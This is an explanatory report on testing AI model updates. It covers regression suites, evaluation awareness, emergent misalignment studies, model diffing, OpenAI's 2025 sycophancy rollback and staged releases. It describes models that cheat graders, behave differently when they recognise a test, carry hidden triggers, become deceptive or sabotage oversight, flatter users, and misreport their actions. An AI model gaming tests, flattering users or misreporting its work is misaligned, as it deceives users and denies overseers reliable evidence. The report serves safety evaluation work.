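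A moving baseline makes small updates especially hard to detect. Suppose three updates each add one point, and the developer tests with 870 questions. Each comparison with the previous version has only about a 15 percent chance of detecting the rise. Comparing the third update with a fixed baseline has an 80 percent chance of detecting the full three points, if 10 percent of answers still flip. More answers will probably have flipped after three updates. If 20 percent have, the chance drops to about 50 percent, still far better than 15 percent.

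### How a reused suite goes stale

These calculations assume that the suite measures the same thing each time. What it measures can change over a series of updates, even if nobody edits a question.

One reason is saturation, which occurs when scores reach the ceiling. Under the item response formula, on questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model that improves from ability 0 to ability 1 raises its score from 50 to 73 percent. The same improvement from ability 3 to ability 4 raises the score only from 95 to 98 percent. With 200 questions, a 23-point rise is easy to detect, but a 3-point rise usually isn't. A developer comparing scores alone might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

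Near the ceiling, flaws in the test also matter more. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of practical tasks for AI agents that another analysis had called saturated. The task had exploitable flaws, and after peralice raised the task's target score, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated to reach it. A model may score higher on such a task because it is better at exploiting the grader.

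Questions can also leak into training. Someone may post them online, or a developer may reuse records of earlier test runs as training data. Even without a leak, a developer that repeatedly picks the candidate that scores best on the suite will gradually favour versions that happen to suit those questions. In a test of dangerous knowledge, a leak usually inflates the score and causes a false alarm. A leak can also make an unsafe model look safe in a test of its behaviour, because the model may have learned the expected behaviour only for the situations in the test.

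Leaked questions can inflate scores more on a small test than on a large one. If ten questions that a model used to get wrong appear in its training data, they could add about ten points to its score on a 100-question test, but less than a tenth of a point on a 14,000-question test. The tiny benchmarks from Maia Polo and colleagues are public, so anyone can train on them.

Developers can keep a suite private and replace questions that have leaked or become too easy. But scores on the new questions are not directly comparable with scores on the old ones. Developers need to run the reference model on the new questions too, or keep enough old questions to place both versions on the same scale, as exam boards do. With a fixed baseline, this means keeping the last fully assessed model available after customers have stopped using it.

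The remaining problem is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and new questions may not solve it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports a broader trend from the institute's pre-release tests, in which several of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

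A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to find cases where the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results, which put such cases at 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without knowing how it changed, a developer cannot tell whether the test made the model look safer or more dangerous.

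The direction seems to vary. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it normally does well.

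peralice found a large effect in the other direction from a single added sentence, which told the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task designed to tempt it fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1 the rate barely moved, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice called the work tentative, and this result comes from one artificial task, but it shows how recognition can distort a comparison between versions. Without the sentence, the update appeared to reduce cheating by 23 points. With it, the apparent reduction was 46 points. A developer could run both versions with and without such a sentence, at twice the cost, to see how much of an improvement depends on the model knowing about the test.

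A model's ability to recognise a test is a more obvious problem for tests of propensity than for tests of knowledge. A chemistry question has the same right answer whether or not the model recognises the test, although the model could deliberately answer it badly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a fixed suite of tests for known risks. The company combines this suite with monitoring during training and deployment, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has also begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. This requires records of real use, which don't exist for a new version until people start using it.

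## Narrow training that changed a model broadly

Experiments on emergent misalignment are strong evidence against rerunning only the tests for the skill an update was meant to change, such as testing only coding after training a model to write better code. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) on one narrow task, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

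### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first announced in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new coding requests.

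The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The rate was about 50 percent when the researchers fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1.

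Three control conditions help narrow down the cause. In one, the model was trained on secure code and did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself explain the effect. In another, the model was trained to comply with harmful requests. It did comply, but it seldom gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. The insecure-code model typically still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who counted refusals could miss its misalignment.

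In the last control, the model trained on the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The model did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent its training answers imply, since secretly adding a flaw to someone's program is malicious and supplying one on request is not. The control also changed the wording of the requests, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

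Detecting this misalignment depends on the test prompts. The researchers could train a model to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so tests without that trigger would miss the misbehavior. Asking for answers as Python code also raised the misalignment rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions.

### Replications and rival explanations

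*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows that the effect doesn't require training on code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets made it broadly misaligned, and matching sets of good advice did not. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect.

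*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models, training them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on good advice. The creators of the harmful datasets had already removed every answer that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous.

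Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived in 20 percent of cases before training and 40 percent afterwards would score 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen's apparent resistance may come from its unusual design, which meant that the fine-tuning method left much of the network untouched.

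In the same study, the eight models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley's eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a score of zero, while deception rose by 0.31. Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, scores on the eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall size of the change, but they were much worse at showing which behaviours had changed.

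Developers would not knowingly train a model on bad advice, and a small amount may do no visible harm. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in the training data, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code was bad. Their most realistic case was models that had learned to cheat on real programming problems, which a developer could cause by accident if the automatic grader has loopholes. These models scored zero for misalignment on the standard questions but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

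*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its experiments also produced misalignment, but the results depended heavily on minor properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Quick repairs, such as Wang and colleagues' restoration of GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, may therefore be less dependable than they look.

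Researchers still dispute the cause. Wang and colleagues think a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. In their view, bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and its other habits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It found internal patterns for character traits after only about 0.22 percent of pretraining, and these early patterns could still alter the finished model's behaviour.

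Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this account. They found that misalignment is strongest on prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. When they extracted the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

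The two accounts suggest different tests. If a few characters cause the problem, a developer can watch for those characters after every update. If the effect spreads from the training data, the developer should concentrate its tests on prompts close to that data, and would need a way to tell which prompts are close.

### Comparing features inside two versions

Model diffing is named after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. One form compares the internal activity of two models. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm.

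Wang and colleagues ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had strengthened. They selected 1,000 candidates with large increases and "steered" the original model with each, adding the feature as the model wrote its answers. They kept the ten that most reliably made the original model misaligned and, when subtracted, made the fine-tuned models behave better. To interpret each feature, they read the texts that activated it most. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", was activated by toxic speech from morally dubious characters.

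This feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. It also strengthened when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a level at which the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. It was more active in a model that had learned to cheat at programming, too. A developer who used the feature as a trigger for closer examination would have examined models that had passed the standard questions.

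But Wang and colleagues already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. When they used only the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had strengthened most. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick it out from the other 99. A real update also involves longer and more varied training, which would change many more features.

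Vetter and colleagues hand-picked about 30 promising features per model, and only 20 percent of them caused misalignment when steered. How much a feature had strengthened did not predict its effect, so large changes are not necessarily the dangerous ones. A feature can also look new only because the dictionary's training text is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how to address this by retraining the dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model separately.

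A dictionary built for the old version may have no entry for something that exists only in the new one. The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. If a feature has strength a in the new model and b in the old one, its relative strength in the new model is

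R = a / (a + b)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means the feature belongs almost entirely to the new model.

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because a dictionary entry that serves both models does more to reduce the total error. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, they found a Qwen feature, present in all five training runs, that controlled censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Earlier research had led them to expect something like this, but they were surprised to find a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted material.

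Most of the features Jiralerspong and Bricken's method flagged did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, it recovered more of the true differences than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false alarms, a trade-off they accept. In preliminary trials, the method also struggled to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, which is a bigger problem for incremental updates. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the technique to such close pairs by amplifying weak differences, and it found features that changed behaviour reproducibly when the researchers manipulated them.

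Anthropic reports using internal comparisons in its release evaluations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was its first to include tools of this general kind, and Jiralerspong and Bricken note that it used model diffing to follow how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a section on model diffing. However, explaining a known behaviour is a different task from deciding which tests to skip. In March 2026, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) stated that Anthropic had not yet applied the new crosscoder to frontier models. It conjectured that such a tool might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

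The work is also slow. Anthropic's interpretability researchers reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on safety.

### Screening the training data

A developer can also examine the data before training on it. One method uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as "evil". Researchers find the "evil" direction by running a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then taking the average difference in its activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how a developer can then measure how far each training example's activations diverge from the base model's along that direction, and flag the examples that diverge most.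 This can catch examples that ordinary AI content filters miss.

Li and colleagues' distance measure could help a developer decide, before training starts, where to test most heavily. They ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged the activations to find the centre of the dataset, then measured how far 822 test prompts lay from that centre. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

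The correlation somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way, averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts, and reported the layer that worked best for each model. The method is therefore more useful for finding regions that need testing than for identifying individual prompts that are safe to skip.

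Screening training data by topic, for example by removing dark fiction, could discard much harmless text. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did.

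Harmful data can also look innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make that model misaligned. This is a particular concern for distillation, because a person reading those sequences would have had no reason to object to them.

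Anthropic lists a training data review as part of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.8. Such a review could consist of people or models reading samples, without using persona vectors.

### Searching for differences in outputs

Comparing outputs requires no access to a model's internals, so outside testers can do it too. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A third model described how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar differences, and summarised each group as a hypothesis. The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

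They compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. For example, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. The method also correctly detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice now gave harmful advice, although this affected only 3.4 percent of the new prompts. Rarer behaviour is harder to find. If something occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of including at least one case, and a single case is unlikely to form a group.

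Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that writes its own prompts and follows up on what it finds. It has ten rounds to look for a difference between two models, and must report none if the evidence doesn't hold up. It found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that its predecessor always refused, which would be a good reason to rerun misuse tests. It also found trivial differences, such as a tendency to name heroes "Elias Thorne".

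The agent raised few false alarms when the two models were identical. When the researchers planted subtle changes, such as making answers about 10 percent longer, it did better than a similar agent that examined only one model. It was better at identifying what had changed than which prompts triggered the change.

The agent and Kempf's method failed on the same model, which its creators had trained to assume that every user was a woman. Both instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption had never appeared in the answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

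*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities each version gives to every possible next word or word fragment. It ranks the words and fragments by how often their probabilities are among those that change most, which can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on even when the input text is unrelated. Another automated search, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), adds statistical checks to limit false alarms, and consistently recovered behaviours that the researchers had planted. For developers, though, comparing outputs before a release is still mostly a proposal. Google DeepMind suggests using its agent on release candidates, but its reported results come from other comparisons.

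### Whether tests should follow the change

Anthropic likens model diffing to reviewing the 50 lines that changed in a million-line program instead of the whole program. But fine-tuning has no dependency graph to show what else a change can affect, and the developer's intention is a poor guide. If Betley's model had been a coding update, coding tests would have found the insecure code and refusal tests would have looked mostly normal, but the update's purpose would have given testers no reason to ask the model about ruling the world.

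Eight general questions were enough to expose the problem in GPT-4o. That is few enough for a developer to ask them after every update, whatever its purpose. This doesn't replace a full assessment, as the zero scores in Domingues and colleagues' study show, but it removes the most obvious weakness of testing only what was supposed to change.

The case for following measured differences is stronger. A fixed suite covers only the problems its designers thought of. The toxic persona feature gave a warning when the standard questions did not, and the DeepMind agent found that refusals had loosened, though nobody had told it to look for that. If a comparison takes hours, it can show where expert testers are most needed.

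A tool that compares two versions of a model can help only with differences it can detect. It will probably miss a hidden trigger that its prompts don't include. It may also miss a change that builds up slowly over several updates, unless the developer uses a fixed baseline. Dangerous capabilities may be even harder to detect. The differences these tools found were mostly in style, tone, political slant and willingness to answer, not in new dangerous skills. If both versions refuse a question about pathogens, their outputs look the same even if one has learned the answer. If both answer, the model comparing them needs enough expertise to recognise which answer would work in a laboratory. Emergent misalignment is a change in how a model tends to behave, so it does not show that training in one subject gives a model dangerous skills in another.

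Testers therefore have good reason to add a test when a tool finds a difference, but only weak reason to drop one when it finds none. False alarms waste testers' time, but testers can count them by checking the differences the tool reports. Misses are harder to count. Kempf and colleagues' evaluation, for example, covers only the differences that a method reports. Testers can partly check for misses by planting behaviours in a model and seeing whether the tool finds them, but the miss rate for real updates is unknown.

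## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with its users and praises them even when they are wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how such models affect novices, gives the example of a model that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 because the user believes it. OpenAI later explained why each of its checks had missed the problem.

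### The release and the rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

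Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

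OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Willison (2025), a software developer, called this account "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one OpenAI published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

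### Several changes in one update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tested many small adjustments separately, combined them in a single model, and then evaluated that model for launch.

Much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights matter because an answer that scores well on one signal may score badly on another.

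The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

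Changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20 percent of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Starting from zero, two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval would pass separate tests but reverse the model's preference when combined.

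OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account describes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

### Why each check missed it

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so testing the parts separately cannot be the whole explanation.

The first checks were offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of prompts. They covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But none of OpenAI's deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their research was not yet part of the launch process. Even an ordinary sycophancy test might have missed some of the problem, since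 most such tests, according to *Invisible Saboteurs*, ask a single question and do not follow a longer conversation.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They could miss a model that praises a user's bad plan, because the user is not malicious and the subject may not look dangerous. OpenAI also measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, but mainly used those results to track long-term progress.

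The spot checks came closest to catching the problem. In these sessions, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to a new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Someone still had to recognise that the change was serious.

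For the last check, an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update.

This result was weak evidence because user ratings were also part of the training reward. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will probably get more of them in a trial, whether it has become more useful or just more agreeable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as including answers tailored to "exploit quirks in the human evaluators". A larger trial would have been less likely to miss rare problems by chance, but it would still have measured the same approval, only more precisely. A longer trial might have helped if users grew tired of the flattery. In its first account, OpenAI admitted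 that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### The decision to launch

The update's metrics were good, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

The decision to release the update was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and a company that cancelled every such update might release very few. But the favourable trial should have done little to reassure the company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10 to about 31 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of sycophantic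 updates do well with users, compared with 80 percent of sound ones. A favourable trial then raises the chance slightly further, to 33 percent. If the real numbers were anything like these, a few more days of testing would have been worthwhile even if cancelling the update was not.

### What OpenAI promised

The second account contained the following commitments:

- OpenAI would treat behaviour problems, including deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do this on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgements, even when A/B tests looked good.
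- "In some cases", it planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which interested users would try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- Spot checks and interactive testing would count for more in the final decision.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the deployment process.
- It would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models, and explain the known limitations of incremental ones.

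The first account had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

### The record by late 2026

OpenAI soon began to measure sycophancy, and for GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored the model's answers in realistic conversations and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main non-reasoning model a sycophancy score of 0.052 (lower is better) on a fixed set of prompts, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paid users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, not the withdrawn version.

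A good result on a sycophancy test is less informative when the model has been trained on a similar score, much as the A/B test was less informative because the model had been trained on thumbs-up data. Results from real conversations are better evidence, although a grader that overlooks some forms of flattery in tests would also overlook them in conversations. Some users still complain, while TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reaches a different view after five informal tests, which are too few to show how common the behaviour is.

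OpenAI has also turned some of its research on emotional reliance into tests. It created test sets for emotional reliance and mental health for an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, and with GPT-5.1 it reported that both subjects had become part of its basic checks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a further version that simulates extended conversations, in which the user's next message depends on the model's last answer. This suits problems that develop gradually. However, the card has no sycophancy score, and emotional reliance is a different problem. A model can praise a foolish investment without encouraging the investor to depend on the model. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing the results.

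The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It had also become less inclined to give up on difficult work, so cancelling it meant losing a real improvement.

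The GPT-6.1 case does not test the hardest part of OpenAI's 2025 promise, which was to act on testers' judgements even when the measurements were favourable. Here the measurements were unfavourable, because the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before employees could use it internally. These tests are weak evidence about a promise made more than a year earlier, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents them as part of the company's response to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra's hacking ability.

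Two other launches went ahead despite a measured decline. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant in offline tests of conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it in early 2026 after online trials showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the results disagreed. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave reassuring results from users more weight than a warning. But this time it had checked the online trial for harmful answers, which is much more relevant than whether users liked the model.

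The second case is GPT-5.5 Instant, which came out that May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable answers on difficult prompts fell from 86.7 to 70.3 percent for gore and from 85.7 to 80.6 percent for sexual content, both statistically significant declines. OpenAI relied on additional safeguards outside the model, including restrictions on both kinds of content for users it believed were under 18. The declines show that "blocking" leaves the company considerable discretion, but they do not show that it broke its promise about personality, because they concerned forbidden content, for which OpenAI already had blocking tests in 2025.

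OpenAI's promise to communicate has left the clearest public record. In April 2025, the company did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a separate safety report on a change to ChatGPT's default models, and it lists separate scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's index of these reports, *Deployment safety*, also has entries for October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but outsiders cannot tell from the index whether OpenAI reports every change. In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed six incidents of unexpected or concerning model behaviour under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026).

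There is much less evidence about the alpha phase. The GPT-5.3 Instant card mentions online experiments but no opt-in phase, and the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 was not open to volunteers. Because OpenAI promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", a launch without one doesn't break the commitment, and outsiders have no clear way to check whether OpenAI is keeping it.

An alpha phase could have helped in April 2025 because volunteers can explain what bothers them, while a thumbs-up records only that they liked an answer. But people who volunteer to test a chatbot may be unusually fond of it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some users were very attached to GPT-4o's manner. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model lacked the rapport they were used to, and OpenAI quickly restored the old one for paying users. Those who complained may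 have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its flattery, but if asked to choose between the models, many would presumably have preferred GPT-4o, even though it scored worse for sycophancy.

### How far the lesson applies to dangerous capabilities

The incident is good evidence that a regression suite can miss a problem nobody designed it to measure. It also shows that asking users whether they like a model is a poor substitute for testing for that problem. Both points also apply to dangerous capabilities, but the way OpenAI discovered this problem doesn't carry over to them.

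Sycophancy is a propensity that appeared in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI had enough feedback to recognise it within three days of the rollout. If an update instead made a model better at designing a pathogen, almost no users would ask questions that revealed the change, and thumbs-up ratings would look normal. Someone who wanted to misuse the ability would have no reason to report it. Withdrawing the update would prevent further use but could not take back instructions that someone had already obtained.

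OpenAI was also better prepared for dangerous capabilities than for sycophancy. It already had tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. But it ran these on "potentially frontier models", and it is unclear from either account whether the April update counted as one. If an update that a developer considers subtle does not qualify for testing, the developer can miss a dangerous new capability even though a suitable test exists.

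## Staged release: CrowdStrike's 2024 outage and restricted previews of AI models

OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT-4o on a small number of users first, but it measured how much they liked the answers, so the trial didn't reveal the problem. Software companies usually run such trials to look for crashes and errors, which are easier to recognise than sycophancy. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without first trying it on a small group of users, and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. AI developers now release some of their most capable models in stages too. They worry mainly about deliberate misuse, and a small trial is much less likely to reveal misuse than to reveal a crash.

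### Canary releases

Engineers call the first small stage a canary release, after the birds miners used to detect dangerous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run online services, describes how a company installs the new version on a small part of its service, the canary, for a limited time and compares it with the rest, the control, which still runs the old version. If the canary does clearly worse than the control, engineers withdraw the change, and otherwise they extend it to more of the service.

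Suppose a new version fails on 20 percent of requests. If the company sends it only 5 percent of traffic, those failures affect 1 percent of all requests (0.20 × 0.05), compared with 20 percent if the company installs it everywhere. Engineers need to track the error rates of the old and new versions separately, because a rise of one percentage point in the overall rate is easy to overlook.

The canary has to resemble normal use. It needs enough traffic to cover the range of user requests, and it should run at busy times, since some faults appear only under heavy load. Google also recommends watching at most about a dozen measures that reflect problems users would notice. Operators start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms.

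A company that releases a new version every day cannot give each one a week-long canary unless the canaries overlap. Google strongly advises against overlapping them because engineers may not be able to tell which change caused a problem. AI developers have the same difficulty when two models come out six days apart, as Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon did.

A canary release also compares each update with whatever version is live at the time, so a series of small increases in the error rate can pass unnoticed.

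Even so, Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* Waze's estimate that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on the navigation app's services, including most of those that users would notice.

### CrowdStrike's lighter path for content updates

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches each computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

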